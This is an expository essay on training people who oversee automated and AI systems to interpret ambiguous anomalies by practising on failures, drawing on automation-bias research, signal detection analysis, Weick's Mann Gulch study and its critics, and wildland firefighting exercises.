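# Training human overseers to interpret ambiguous anomalies by practising on failures

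## What overseers must do with an ambiguous anomaly

Failure practice is training in which people work through simulated, staged or deliberately inserted failures. Pilots, plant operators and firefighters train this way, and some researchers now propose similar exercises for people who oversee AI. An overseer here is anyone who monitors an automated or AI system and can question, correct or stop it. Much of the difficulty of that job comes from ambiguous anomalies, which are departures from expected behaviour that fit more than one explanation, each calling for a different response.

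In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure and three other quantities within their target ranges until something breaks. If the oxygen reading drops below its range, a valve may be blocked or leaking and the capsule running short of oxygen, or the sensor may have failed while the oxygen is fine. In a real plant, a brief dip might also be a harmless fluctuation.

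The operator first has to notice the drop (detection). In the simulation a master alarm lights up, but if it failed, someone would need to be looking at the right display. Then she has to work out what the drop means (interpretation). For most faults she can do this by checking two to four other readings, such as a tank level, a flow meter or a graph of recent values. A leak should affect several of these, but a dead sensor might not. She can identify the most complex faults with certainty only by intervening and watching what the system does next. Crisis researchers call this sensemaking, in which people build an account of what is happening and revise it as they act. Finally, she has to respond by sending a repair order that names the specific cause and controlling the affected subsystem by hand during the 60 seconds the repair takes. If she names the wrong cause, the fault remains and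 she has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the oversight of AI systems along similar lines. In their framework, monitoring succeeds when the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, she then needs the authority and skill to act, and a workable action must exist. They suggest that training can improve detection by directing attention to the cues that matter, and interpretation by providing clear standards for what counts as a problem and feedback on past outcomes. They developed the framework at a research seminar and applied it to four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, but did not test whether any form of training improves detection or interpretation.

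### Rare failures and lost practice

Overseers need special practice even though they spend their working lives next to the system. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the explanation that most later work starts from. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which in a process plant often means handling abnormal conditions. Automation also removes the daily hands-on work through which operators used to learn how the plant behaves. An operator who takes over in an emergency therefore needs more skill than usual but has had less practice than the manual operators who came before her.

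Some of the loss is physical. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that long spells of watching turn the experienced operator back into a beginner. Lack of practice harms the operator's judgement as well as her control, because it can create an ambiguous anomaly. If the process starts to swing after she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has corrected too hard.

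Overseers also lose knowledge. People easily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by trying things and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching alone. Overseers lose track of the plant's current state too. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an overseer called in by an alarm has no time to do this.

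She also cannot make up for this by watching closely. Studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. And when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person cannot check each decision. She can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this an impossible task if the designers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate.

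Bainbridge reached the counterintuitive conclusion that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument about what overseers lack is persuasive, but it leaves open whether artificial practice can restore it, and she had doubts about some kinds of artificial practice.

### Missing a fault and misreading it

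Researchers define complacency as checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. An operator who stops opening the history graphs after a quiet month is complacent if the system fails often enough to justify looking at them, but she may be using her time well if it almost never fails and a failure would do little harm. We therefore can't conclude that an operator who rarely checks is complacent without knowing how reliable the system is.

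Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane, which require different handling. When a decision aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the aircraft motion they could feel contradicted it.

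Two kinds of error follow. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows the machine's wrong advice or diagnosis. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment that produced both. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it made an average of 2.44 omission errors on these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, such as to reset a gauge that was in its normal range, and students made an average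 of 3.92 commission errors by following them.

The aid also helped people respond correctly to more events overall, so they would have done worse if they had distrusted it completely.

Manzey and colleagues distinguish three ways people make commission errors. Some never open the readings that would expose a wrong diagnosis, some open them and still side with the aid, and some open them without taking in what they show. Training people only to check more often would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the other two. A person who sees contradictory evidence and discounts it already has the information she needs. She goes wrong because of her frame, the working explanation that determines which signals she looks for and how she interprets them.

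The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias in experts or beginners. This is some reason for pessimism, but the conclusion lumps together quite different kinds of training, such as telling people to verify, letting them repeat a task and confronting them with a failure.

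### Four kinds of failure practice

One kind of practice exposes trainees to machine failures. They work with the aid while it gives a wrong diagnosis or misses a fault, and so learn first-hand that it can fail, though not necessarily what its failures look like. Manzey and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments on the same life-support task, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. But Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting the computer if trainers artificially raise its failure rate. Although she offered no experiment to support this, it is what would happen if exposure taught only suspicion.

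Rehearsal of known emergencies aims instead to make the correct response to an identified fault automatic through repetition, which saves time when a failure develops too quickly for diagnosis. According to Bainbridge, it requires frequent practice on a simulator that closely matches the real system, and enough understanding of how the system fails to cover every category of failure. A drilled response is most useful once the operator knows which emergency she is in. If an oxygen reading fits a leak and a dead sensor equally well, a perfect drill for leaks might even do harm by making a leak the first explanation she thinks of.

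In varied surprise scenarios, the trainer knows what is wrong and the trainee does not, and the fault changes from one session to the next. This is closer to the real task, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of specific responses, in the hope that trainees would apply what they had learned to situations they had never practised, which psychologists call transfer. She added that practice at recognising particular faults was not enough to prepare people for unknown ones.

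The remaining kind is learning from one's own errors. The trainee commits to a diagnosis, acts on it, finds out that she was wrong and works out why, often in a debriefing, which is a structured review of what people noticed, believed and did. This is directly relevant to Bainbridge's operator, who cannot tell whether a problem comes from a faulty plant or from her own heavy-handed control, because the trainee is studying her own error rather than the machine's.

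Real exercises combine exposure to machine failure, surprise, and learning from one's own errors. A trainee who gets a wrong diagnosis from an aid without warning experiences the first two, and if she acts on the diagnosis, she also has an error of her own to learn from. When such an exercise works, researchers need a careful comparison to tell which of the three was responsible.

### Suspicion and discrimination

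We also need to define carefully what it means for training to "work", because an overseer may catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. Suppose an overseer flags half of all real failures and wrongly flags 16% of sound outputs. After a course of staged failures, she flags 84% of real failures, but also half of the sound outputs. If one output in a hundred is faulty, then in every thousand outputs she now catches about eight faults instead of five, and her false alarms rise from about 158 to 495.

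Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, separates the two things that might have changed. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers evidence until she has enough to justify intervening. Let H be the share of real failures that she flags and F the share of sound outputs that she flags. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

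d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, measures how well an overseer tells real failures from harmless oddities. It is zero if she flags both at the same rate. The response criterion, c, measures how much evidence she wants before she treats something as a failure. It is positive if she is reluctant to flag and negative if she flags readily. In the invented example, c falls from about 0.5 before the course to about −0.5 after it, while d′ stays at about 1, so the course has made her more suspicious without improving her ability to recognise real failures.

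*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows the same arithmetic on real data, with the criterion moving the other way. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI model that was right in exactly 75% of cases by design. One group saw a single verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with an explanation. Here, overriding the advice counts as flagging it.

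| What people saw | Wrong advice overridden (H) | Correct advice overridden (F) | d′ | c | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict | 43.8% | 32.2% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts with explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 66.9% |

For the first row, z(0.438) is −0.156 and z(0.322) is −0.462. Their difference gives a d′ of 0.31, and half their sum, with the sign reversed, gives a c of 0.31. In the second row, the criterion is much higher but discrimination is almost the same. If every decision is treated as independent, the standard error of the difference in d′ is roughly 0.14, twice the difference itself, while the shift in c is more than three times its standard error. Mishra and colleagues also interpret their results as showing that the displays changed how often people followed the advice, with no sign that people had become better at telling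 good advice from bad.

Yet the second group made more correct decisions, because the AI was right three times out of four and deferring to it more often therefore raised people's scores. Someone who followed every verdict would have scored 75%, higher than either group. If the AI had been wrong three times out of four and people had overridden it at the same rates, the ranking would have reversed, with about 50% correct for the single verdict and 46% for the fuller display. Evaluations of failure practice can mislead in the same way, because the more failures a test contains, the more it favours suspicious trainees over trusting ones.

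People in the experiment also misread a cue they were shown. When the photograph verdict and the specification verdict agreed, displaying that agreement cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Yet the agreement was uninformative, because the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed, and both came from the same underlying model. Participants had no chance to learn this, since Mishra and colleagues tested interfaces, not training, and never told them which of their decisions had been right. Practice might teach that sort of lesson.

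Studies of failure practice should therefore test whether it improves discrimination or only raises suspicion. An overseer who opens more readings may achieve a higher d′ because she has more evidence, without interpreting any of it better. The life-support simulation lets researchers separate these two effects, because each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and then shows for ten seconds. They can compare the readings she opened with the conclusion she reached. They still need to include sound diagnoses along with the wrong ones, since an operator who rejects everything the aid tells her will never make a commission error.

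## Weick's account of how sensemaking fails in a crisis

Much of the research on sensemaking goes back to a study of one forest fire by Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist at the University of Michigan. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) tried to explain why thirteen firefighters died in Mann Gulch, a small valley in Montana, when a way to survive was in front of them. He worked from a single book, *Young Men and Fire* (Maclean, 1992). Maclean had fought forest fires as a teenager and spent his last years reconstructing this one.

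### The fire of 5 August 1949

Lightning had probably started the fire in a dead tree the day before. The Forest Service sent smokejumpers, who parachute to remote fires while they are still small. Fifteen jumped at about 4 p.m., in 97-degree heat. Their radio smashed on landing because its parachute failed to open. On the ground they met James Harrison, a local fire guard who had been fighting the fire alone for four hours.

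The men expected what smokejumpers called a 10:00 fire, one they could surround by ten o'clock the next morning. Robert Sallee, one of the survivors, was not worried because the fire was on top of a ridge, the hottest part of the day was over, and the flames would have to burn down across a saddle before they could climb again (official report, quoted in Rothermel, 1993, *Mann Gulch Fire*).

Other signs did not fit. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, scouted ahead and came back worried that the thick forest near the landing site was a death trap. He told his second in command, William Hellman, to take the crew across the gulch and down towards the Missouri River, where they could attack the fire from a safer side. But Dodge and Harrison then stopped for a quick meal, and a crew member, David Navon, took photographs. Weick argues that the others took this as evidence that the fire could not be serious,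 though the flames across the gulch looked intense.

Dodge caught up with the crew at about 5:40. Roughly five minutes later he saw that the fire had jumped the gulch and lay between them and the river. He was probably the only one who saw it. He turned the crew round and led them back up the gulch, climbing at an angle through tall, dry grass. After about eight minutes he told them to drop their tools. Two minutes after that he stopped and set fire to the grass in front of them.

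Dodge wanted to burn off the grass so that the main fire would have no fuel when it reached him. He called to the men to lie down with him in the ashes. Somebody answered, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and nobody joined him. Dodge lay on his face for about 14 minutes while the fire passed over, and got up unhurt. Sallee and Walter Rumsey climbed straight to the top of the slope and squeezed through a crevice in the rock wall there. The other thirteen died, most of them within a minute or two.

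### Understanding and structure collapse together

Weick argues that the crew's understanding of the fire and its role structure failed together, and that each failure made the other worse. The foreman normally walked in front, sized up the fire and looked for escape routes. The second in command walked at the back, repeated orders and made sure the men understood them. When Dodge, the foreman, put Hellman, his second in command, in front, nobody was left at the back to do this, and the man choosing the route was more used to passing on orders than to working them out. The line spread out and Navon tried to take the lead. Dodge then ordered the men to drop their tools. Weick suggests that a firefighter running from a fire without his tools no longer quite knows who he is or why he should obey a foreman.

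The men could not make sense of the fire and needed someone to explain it, but they barely knew each other, had hardly spoken all afternoon, and were now spread out in smoke and noise. As Dodge's orders stopped making sense to them, he lost the authority that might have made them listen to the next one, and when he finally lit a fire of his own, they thought he had gone mad.

Weick calls this a cosmology episode, in which people suddenly feel that the world is no longer orderly and at the same moment lose the means of restoring order. He draws on Freud, who held that panic follows the break-up of a group rather than causing it, because ties to other people make a danger seem smaller. Weick cites the survivors as support. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and Dodge kept thinking of the crew as a group he had to save.

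Weick's remedy is for people to respond to a loss of understanding by rebuilding the group's structure, and to a loss of structure by rebuilding their understanding. If people turn to one another when they no longer understand what is happening, the group will become stronger.

### Four sources of resilience

*Improvisation and bricolage.* Bricolage means making what one needs out of whatever is at hand. Dodge had worked mostly in timber, where an escape fire burns too slowly to help, and there is no evidence that he had ever heard of the tactic. But he knew that a fire needs fuel, and he probably knew the Forest Service's emergency guidelines, which told men to start a backfire if they could, to get to thinner fuel near a ridge top, to turn into the fire and work through it, and to choose for themselves where the fire would hit them. Weick concedes that it is a bit of a stretch to fit the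 escape fire to all four. He thinks that people under pressure usually fall back on their most practised response, which here was running, and that people who routinely work in disorder and know their materials intimately are better able to invent something. This would favour broad hands-on experience over drills, although the only evidence for it here is Dodge's case.

In what Weick calls a virtual role system, each person keeps the whole crew's roles in mind, so he can take over any that falls vacant. He can also imagine what the foreman is seeing and trying to do. Weick suggests that men who could have put themselves in Dodge's place would have been less puzzled by his fire, or might have thought of a solution of their own. Of Weick's proposals, this one bears most directly on the crew's refusal. He connects it with his research with Karlene Roberts on aircraft carriers, where people who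 avoid accidents make sure they have a way out before they get into anything. Carriers are among the high-reliability organisations that fire services later drew on.

Weick takes the idea of an attitude of wisdom from the psychologist John Meacham, who defined wisdom as knowing things without too much confidence or too much caution. The crew had good reason to expect a small fire, since most of the fires they jumped on were small. But a group whose job is to put fires out before they grow learns little about big ones, much as Bainbridge's plant operators learn little about the breakdowns that automation leaves to them. Weick considers overcautious people as closed-minded as overconfident ones, because both have stopped being curious. Wisdom in this sense therefore differs from suspicion. A crew that treated every fire as deadly would only have lowered its response criterion, and would have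 been no better at recognising the fires that do kill. Doubt also takes time. Maclean remarked that if Socrates had been the foreman, he and his crew would have burned while they sat considering the matter.

Weick's last proposal is *respectful interaction*, in which people trust one another's reports enough to act on them, report honestly themselves, and hold on to their own perceptions while trying to reconcile them with other people's. He contrasts this with the collision of two 747s at Tenerife in 1977, in which, on his account, a copilot strongly suspected that another aircraft was on the runway but said nothing as his captain began to take off. He also cites Robert Ginnett's research on airline captains, which found that those whom examiners rated as excellent team leaders spent more time building the team when it first met. One told his crew that the airline assigned seats by seniority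 and not by competence, so he would be glad to hear about anything they noticed. Dodge had not built up his crew in this way, and he had no time to earn the men's trust when he needed it.

### Acting in order to understand

Weick's *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988), published five years before the Mann Gulch article, describes a dilemma that any overseer may face. People in a crisis find out what is happening by acting and watching the result, but the same action often makes the crisis worse. Weick calls this enactment, meaning that people partly create the situation they then have to deal with.

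Suppose an operator sees a low oxygen reading and suspects a dead sensor. She can raise the flow of oxygen and watch whether the reading moves. If it doesn't, she has good evidence that the sensor is dead, but she has also been pumping oxygen into a cabin that may have had enough. The longer she tests, the more she changes the situation she set out to diagnose. Bainbridge's operator, who cannot tell a faulty plant from her own overcorrection, is at a later stage of the same problem.

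Weick argued that commitment, capacity and expectations affect how well people make sense of a crisis. People who have committed to an interpretation concentrate on the parts of the situation they feel able to handle and overlook the rest. So practice might help people notice more by expanding what they know how to do.

Neither acting nor waiting is always the safer choice in a crisis. In *Reflections on Enacted Sensemaking in the Bhopal Disaster*, Weick (2010) concluded that staff at the Indian pesticide plant where gas leaked in 1984 had accepted weak explanations, doubted them too little and seldom updated them. He also concluded that what little enactment there was prolonged the crisis. *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, a 2014 review, lists the unclear status of enactment among the theory's main limitations. Another is its neglect of how people make sense of what is still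 to come, which an overseer has to do when deciding whether to intervene.

### How a frame is adopted and replaced

Weick describes how understanding collapses but gives less detail about how one person's interpretation changes from minute to minute. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues later tried to supply that detail in their data-frame theory. Weick cites Klein's earlier work on how fire commanders make quick decisions. The theory's central claim is that a few pieces of data suggest a frame, which then determines what else counts as data.

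The operator with the low oxygen reading begins with a few anchors, the cues that first bring an explanation to mind. These might be the reading itself and a leak she dealt with last week. She adopts the frame "leak" and elaborates it by looking for what a leak should produce, such as a falling tank level. If she finds it, the frame becomes richer, and she may stop there, because people tend to stop sensemaking once data and frame seem to fit.

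If the tank level is steady, it doesn't fit her frame. She can preserve the frame by explaining the level away, perhaps as a slow gauge, and sometimes that is right, since gauges do fail. Or she can question the frame by checking whether the data are sound and whether she has been assuming something false. If she still doubts it, she may compare "leak" with "dead sensor" and look for a reading that would differ between them. Finally, she may reframe, which gives her new anchors and can make evidence she had dismissed important. If no frame fits, she has to search for one, often by acting.

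Dodge seems to have gone through most of this. He began with the frame of a routine fire, questioned it when he saw the forest around the landing site, and replaced it when he saw flames ahead. Most of his men never saw those flames, so when he turned them round, they were given his conclusion without the evidence for it.

Klein and his colleagues hold that experts and beginners reason in much the same way, but experts have more and better frames to choose from. Practising on failures could therefore help in two ways. It might make people more willing to question a frame, which on its own is close to lowering the response criterion. Or it might teach them rival explanations and which cue separates them, which should improve discrimination. The theory has no rule for how much misfit should overturn a frame, so trainers cannot use it to decide how much doubt to teach.

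### How much time the men had

The men's beliefs hardly mattered if nobody could have escaped the fire. In a paper subtitled *A Race That Couldn't Be Won*, Richard Rothermel, a Forest Service fire scientist, used mathematical models of fire spread, survivors' accounts and evidence from the site to estimate how fast the fire and the men moved.

| Stretch | Crew's average speed | Fire's estimated speed | Fire's distance behind at the end |
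|---|---|---|---|
| Turning back to dropping tools (450 yards) | 170 feet a minute | 170–280 feet a minute | 75–100 yards |
| Dropping tools to the escape fire (240 yards) | 360 feet a minute | 360–610 feet a minute | 50 yards |
| Beyond the escape fire (100 yards for the slowest men) | about 400 feet a minute | 600–750 feet a minute | none |

The men sped up at every stage, but the fire accelerated more. Their retreat up the gulch had taken them out of the timber and into open grass, where the wind was stronger and fire spreads faster. At the escape fire they had 15 to 30 seconds before the flames arrived, and Rothermel estimates that those who stopped there stayed for no more than 15 seconds. Even a calm man in a well-organised crew could not have worked out an unfamiliar tactic in that time.

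The first stretch was different. Rothermel estimates that the fire reached the turning point four to six minutes after the men had left it, and that they lost most of that lead by walking uphill at about two miles an hour, still carrying packs and tools. He suspects they did not yet realise how serious the danger was. If they had dropped everything at once and kept up the 360 feet a minute they managed later, they would have reached the site of the escape fire about four minutes earlier, with only 100 to 140 yards left to the rock wall where Sallee and Rumsey got out. It is doubtful whether tired men could have held that pace for 690 yards in such heat, but the calculation suggests that interpretation mattered most when the danger still looked moderate.

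Rothermel calls his timings "reconstructed estimates", and they are less independent of Maclean, Weick's source, than they look. Much of Rothermel's information came from Maclean and a colleague, and Wildfire Today reports that Maclean used Rothermel's graph of the race in his book. The clock times are also in dispute. Rothermel worked back from Harrison's watch, which stopped at 5:56, but Weick, citing Maclean, reports that another victim's watch read 5:42 and that a member of the official inquiry persuaded three witnesses to change their testimony about the timing. The eight slow minutes are the most interesting part of the reconstruction but also the weakest, because they depend on those clock times.

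Rothermel's reconstruction also undermines part of Weick's account. Weick counts fifteen people who rejected Dodge's order, but Rothermel concludes from where the bodies lay that four of them were probably already ahead when Dodge lit his fire, and so may never have heard the order. Sallee and Rumsey did see Dodge's fire and thought it would somehow shield them from the main one. They were wrong, but they were still interpreting what they saw, and they survived by following the edge of his fire uphill. A third man climbed with them as far as the rock wall and died below it, so staying with others was not enough to save him.

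### Criticism of Weick's use of his source

Thomas Basbøll of Copenhagen Business School has argued for years that Weick misread Maclean. In *Error and Blame, part 1* (2015), he disputes that the men held the "stubborn belief" in a 10:00 fire that Weick's argument relies on. Smokejumpers called every fire they jumped on a 10:00 fire, and since the 1930s Forest Service policy had been to aim for control by ten the next morning. Basbøll quotes Maclean as saying that the men had given up hope of finishing by morning once they saw they would have to attack from the rear. He finds no place in the book where they ignore clues. The fire turned deadly where the terrain hid it from them.

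This criticism is largely convincing, but it does not refute the whole argument, because expecting a longer job is different from expecting danger. Sallee and Rumsey both said that the crew was not worried about safety at 5:40, and Navon was still taking photographs. The men seem to have revised their estimate of how long the fire would last but not their belief that they were safe from it. "Stubborn" is the wrong word for this mistake, which was reasonable given what they could see.

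Another problem is that Weick gave conflicting accounts of the tools, as Basbøll's *hang on to your tools* (2009) points out. In 1993 he wrote that the crew disintegrated because the men dropped their tools, but in a 1996 article he wrote that they died because they kept them. Rothermel reports that searchers found all the tools within a 100-foot circle, which supports the 1993 account that the men dropped them. But Weick has no direct evidence that losing the tools made the men lose their identity as a crew, and Rothermel's report does not show this either.

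Basbøll also objects that Weick blames the wrong people. According to *Error and Blame, part 4* (2015), Maclean wrote that the men did not panic and that their foreman, Dodge, performed brilliantly, while Weick wrote of panic and failed leadership. The 1993 article is kinder to Dodge than this suggests, since Weick admires his inventiveness and allows that poor training or the culture of the time may explain the failures. *Error and Blame, part 3* (2015) raises an objection that matters more for training. It argues that Weick treats the 10:00 fire as the crew's belief and leaves out the policy behind it. If an organisation gives its staff a frame along with their orders, it can't expect an exercise to remove that frame.

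There have been few replies. Basbøll says that Weick answered him with two short rejoinders. One is quoted in the comments on Foss (2010), *Pomo Periscope XX*, and concerns a different story, about soldiers lost in the Alps who find their way back with a map of the Pyrenees. Critics showed that Weick had reproduced much of that story almost word for word from a poem by Miroslav Holub. Weick answered that he had lost the original and reconstructed the story as best he could, and that he credited Holub once he learned the source. That reply does not settle what happened in Mann Gulch. Tim Vogus, another sensemaking researcher, told Basbøll that judging such work as right or wrong was too limiting and that he hoped for a synthesis. Others say that Weick only wanted to make people think. That may be a fair defence of a parable, but a trainer changing how crews prepare for fires needs to know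 whether the events happened as Weick described them.

Even if Weick's retelling is accurate, it covers only one case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Many other crews must have expected a routine fire and gone home safely. Without comparing this crew with those, nobody can tell whether loss of structure caused the men to misunderstand the fire, whether the fire scattered them, or how often a crew that loses its structure in this way survives.

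### What the theory implies for training

The escape fire was itself an ambiguous anomaly. A foreman who sets fire to the grass in front of his own men may have had a brilliant idea or may have panicked, and the two call for opposite responses. Dodge understood the main fire well enough to save himself, but he could not pass that understanding on to his men in the seconds he had. If Weick is even partly right, individual practice is not enough for people who work together. They also need to see one another do unusual things, and hear the reasons, before they face an emergency that leaves no time to explain.

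Rothermel describes a fire at which something like this may have helped. In August 1985, a severe crown fire in Idaho trapped 73 firefighters, who lay under reflective shelters for one to two hours. Nobody tried to run. Someone who had never heard of this tactic would think lying still in a burning forest as mad as Dodge lying down in the ashes. One bulldozer operator who had missed the survival training had to be pulled from his machine and put in a shelter. All 73 survived, and five needed hospital treatment. But they also had working radios and cleared safety zones larger than football fields, so their survival does not show how much the training contributed.

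They had also learned one known response to one recognised danger, whereas Dodge's men would have needed to judge an action that nobody had practised. Training them to obey any strange order would have saved those within reach, provided there was room for them in the ashes, but it would also make a crew follow a foreman who really had panicked. Dodge's men had no way to tell a sound order from a panicked one in fifteen seconds, and Weick's theory gives no evidence that practice can teach this. Testing whether it can would require scenarios in which the leader's strange order is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Researchers have since run controlled experiments on varied and unpredictable practice, mostly with pilots.

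## How wildland fire crews and outdoor leaders practise for failure

American fire agencies changed how they trained crews after the South Canyon fire in Colorado, without waiting for such experiments. The fire killed fourteen firefighters on 6 July 1994. According to the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), which publishes training and operating standards for these agencies, a wall of flame raced up a hillside towards crews on the fire's west flank. Twelve people died near the fireline, the strip of ground that crews clear of fuel, and two helicopter crew members died trying to escape from the ridge top. The other 35 escaped down the far side of the ridge or survived under fire shelters.

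### The 1995 workshop

Eleven months later, Ted Putnam of the Forest Service brought firefighters, psychologists and sociologists together in Missoula, Montana, for five days. The agencies employed many fire researchers at the time, but none of their staff studied firefighters. Klein and Weick gave keynote talks, and the group visited Mann Gulch on the third day. In *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop*, Putnam (1995) wrote that 23 firefighters who had died since 1990 might have survived if they had dropped their tools and run faster.

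Workshop participants found that instructors taught the parts of sizing up a fire in class, but did little to check whether trainees could combine them on a real fire. Most firefighters who could size up a fire became worse at it as the fire sped up, so the group called for faster simulations. The group also wanted trainees to say or write down what they expected a fire to do, then compare this with what it did. Otherwise, Putnam warned, people revise their memory of the prediction to fit the outcome and get worse at predicting. Comparing recorded predictions with outcomes is probably the workshop's most useful idea for training interpretation, because it gives people feedback on what they believed as well as on what happened.

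Some of the other advice is that a firefighter who wavers between two readings of a situation should assume the worse one, because people tend to underestimate danger. If she is wondering whether the fire is bad enough to order a retardant drop, she should order it. That may be sensible when a false alarm wastes a flight and a miss leads to deaths, but it only lowers her response criterion, meaning the amount of evidence she needs before acting.

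The group also asked whether firefighting culture allowed anyone to say that a fire was about to blow up. It recommended crew resource management, airline training in which crews practise communication, leadership and assertiveness alongside technical decisions. The participants based these proposals on experience and memory because the agencies kept good records of deaths but did not routinely collect reports of near misses.

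### High-reliability organisations

Putnam's group wanted fire agencies to model themselves on high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous and complex work with very few disasters. The group cited nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers as examples. Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later set out five principles for such organisations in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

The best known is preoccupation with failure. People treat a small lapse or a near miss as a possible sign of something wrong with the whole system, and they worry when things have gone well for a long time. Reluctance to simplify means keeping several explanations open and not assuming too soon that a new event is of a familiar kind. Sensitivity to operations means paying close attention to what is happening at the front line. Commitment to resilience means being able to contain errors and recover from them,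 and deference to expertise means letting whoever knows most about the problem make the decisions, whatever their rank.

Preoccupation with failure would make an overseer check sooner, but on its own it could teach her only to be suspicious. Reluctance to simplify should do more to help her tell anomalies apart, because it keeps her considering rival explanations.

The main objection to the principles is that researchers drew them largely from organisations that already had a reputation for safety. The definition Putnam quotes even makes reputation a criterion, since an organisation must be seen to have met its safety goals. Putnam also lists seven components of these organisations' safety culture, with percentages that add up to 100, from accountability (23.2%) down to maturity (8.0%). But as he presents them, the figures cover only high-reliability organisations, so they can't show how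 these differ from organisations that fail. A badly run plant might also hold serious meetings about near misses. Accident inquiries that find the good habits missing aren't conclusive either, because investigators who know that a disaster happened will look for lapses. The principles are reasonable suggestions about what to practise, but they are weak evidence that practising it prevents accidents.

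### A tactical decision game

Fire agencies borrowed one of their main exercises, the tactical decision game (TDG), from the US Marine Corps. A TDG is a short problem that puts a player in command with too little time and information. Schmitt, who had written more than thirty of them for Marines, described them in *Designing good TDGs* (1996) as nothing more than a sketch map and a couple of paragraphs of text. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG) produced an early TDG workbook through an exchange with the Marine Corps University.

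Steinle (2023), in *Utilizing Situation Awareness*, sets an exercise on a wildlife refuge in Kansas. The facilitator tells the player that it is one o'clock on an April afternoon and she is the incident commander. A 15-acre fire is running through tall grass and dry leaf litter towards a forest on lower ground. The wind is steady, and a front should arrive around midnight. The ground is so wet that engines must keep to the gravel roads. The refuge manager wants her to do as little damage as possible, and biologists want the fire kept out of some replanted areas. She has three minutes to assess the situation and start talking to the people she needs.

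The facilitator withholds several facts. The low forest is so wet that it will burn weakly, if at all, so a fire that looks alarming may be about to run out of fuel. Patches of soft ground can trap the crew's all-terrain vehicles, and the dirt track to the west has nowhere for an engine to turn round. The facilitator can also make things harder at any point by having an engine get stuck, the wind shift hours early, or a county crew arrive and start work without asking first.

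Afterwards the group discusses four questions: what was planned, what happened, why it happened, and what to do next time. NWCG's *Design and Delivery of Tactical Decision Games* (2018) adds questions about the player's reasoning, such as what she had assumed and which information mattered most to her. The others can then see how she framed the situation and challenge it.

The rules train more than individual judgement. The player must give her decision as spoken orders to the people playing her crew, and may not say what she "would" do. The facilitator doesn't announce beforehand who will answer, so everyone must think through the commander's problem. This comes close to the virtual role system that Weick hoped would let any crew member take over a vacant role.

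### The sand-table exercise

Crews often play these games around a box of sand shaped into hills and valleys, with toy engines, yarn for roads and cotton batting for smoke. In one of the workbook's examples, the player is in a helicopter over a new 10-acre fire. Her engines are fifteen minutes from the turn-off and will have to cross a narrow bridge. A rural fire crew is already at work below, two of them in shorts and without boots, and there seem to be soldiers trying to put the fire out. She can't reach any of them by radio.

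As the game goes on, the facilitator announces how much time has passed and controls how engines and crews move on the table. An ambulance may turn up with its siren on, a car may speed away from the fire, or a squad of soldiers may appear on the slope directly above a patch of flames. Nobody tells the player who sent the soldiers, whether they know what they are doing, or whether the bridge will hold a loaded engine. If she asks about something she could not know, the facilitator can reply that it is unknown.

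These are good ambiguous anomalies. The car, for example, could belong to a frightened resident, an arsonist or someone carrying a casualty. The exercise also leaves room for improvisation, since the player has to organise people who don't answer to her and whose radios don't match hers. The workbook tells facilitators to encourage unusual solutions. In the review, they ask why she chose to fight the fire herself or to manage the whole incident, and then how she communicated her decision to the others.

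Both exercises have a weakness as training in interpretation. NWCG insists that a game should have no textbook answer, which is sensible for tactics because several plans may work. But whether a bridge will hold an engine is a question of fact, and a player who never learns the answer can't find out that she misread the signs. Facilitators can supply an outcome from their own judgement, though the lesson then depends on how well they know fire.

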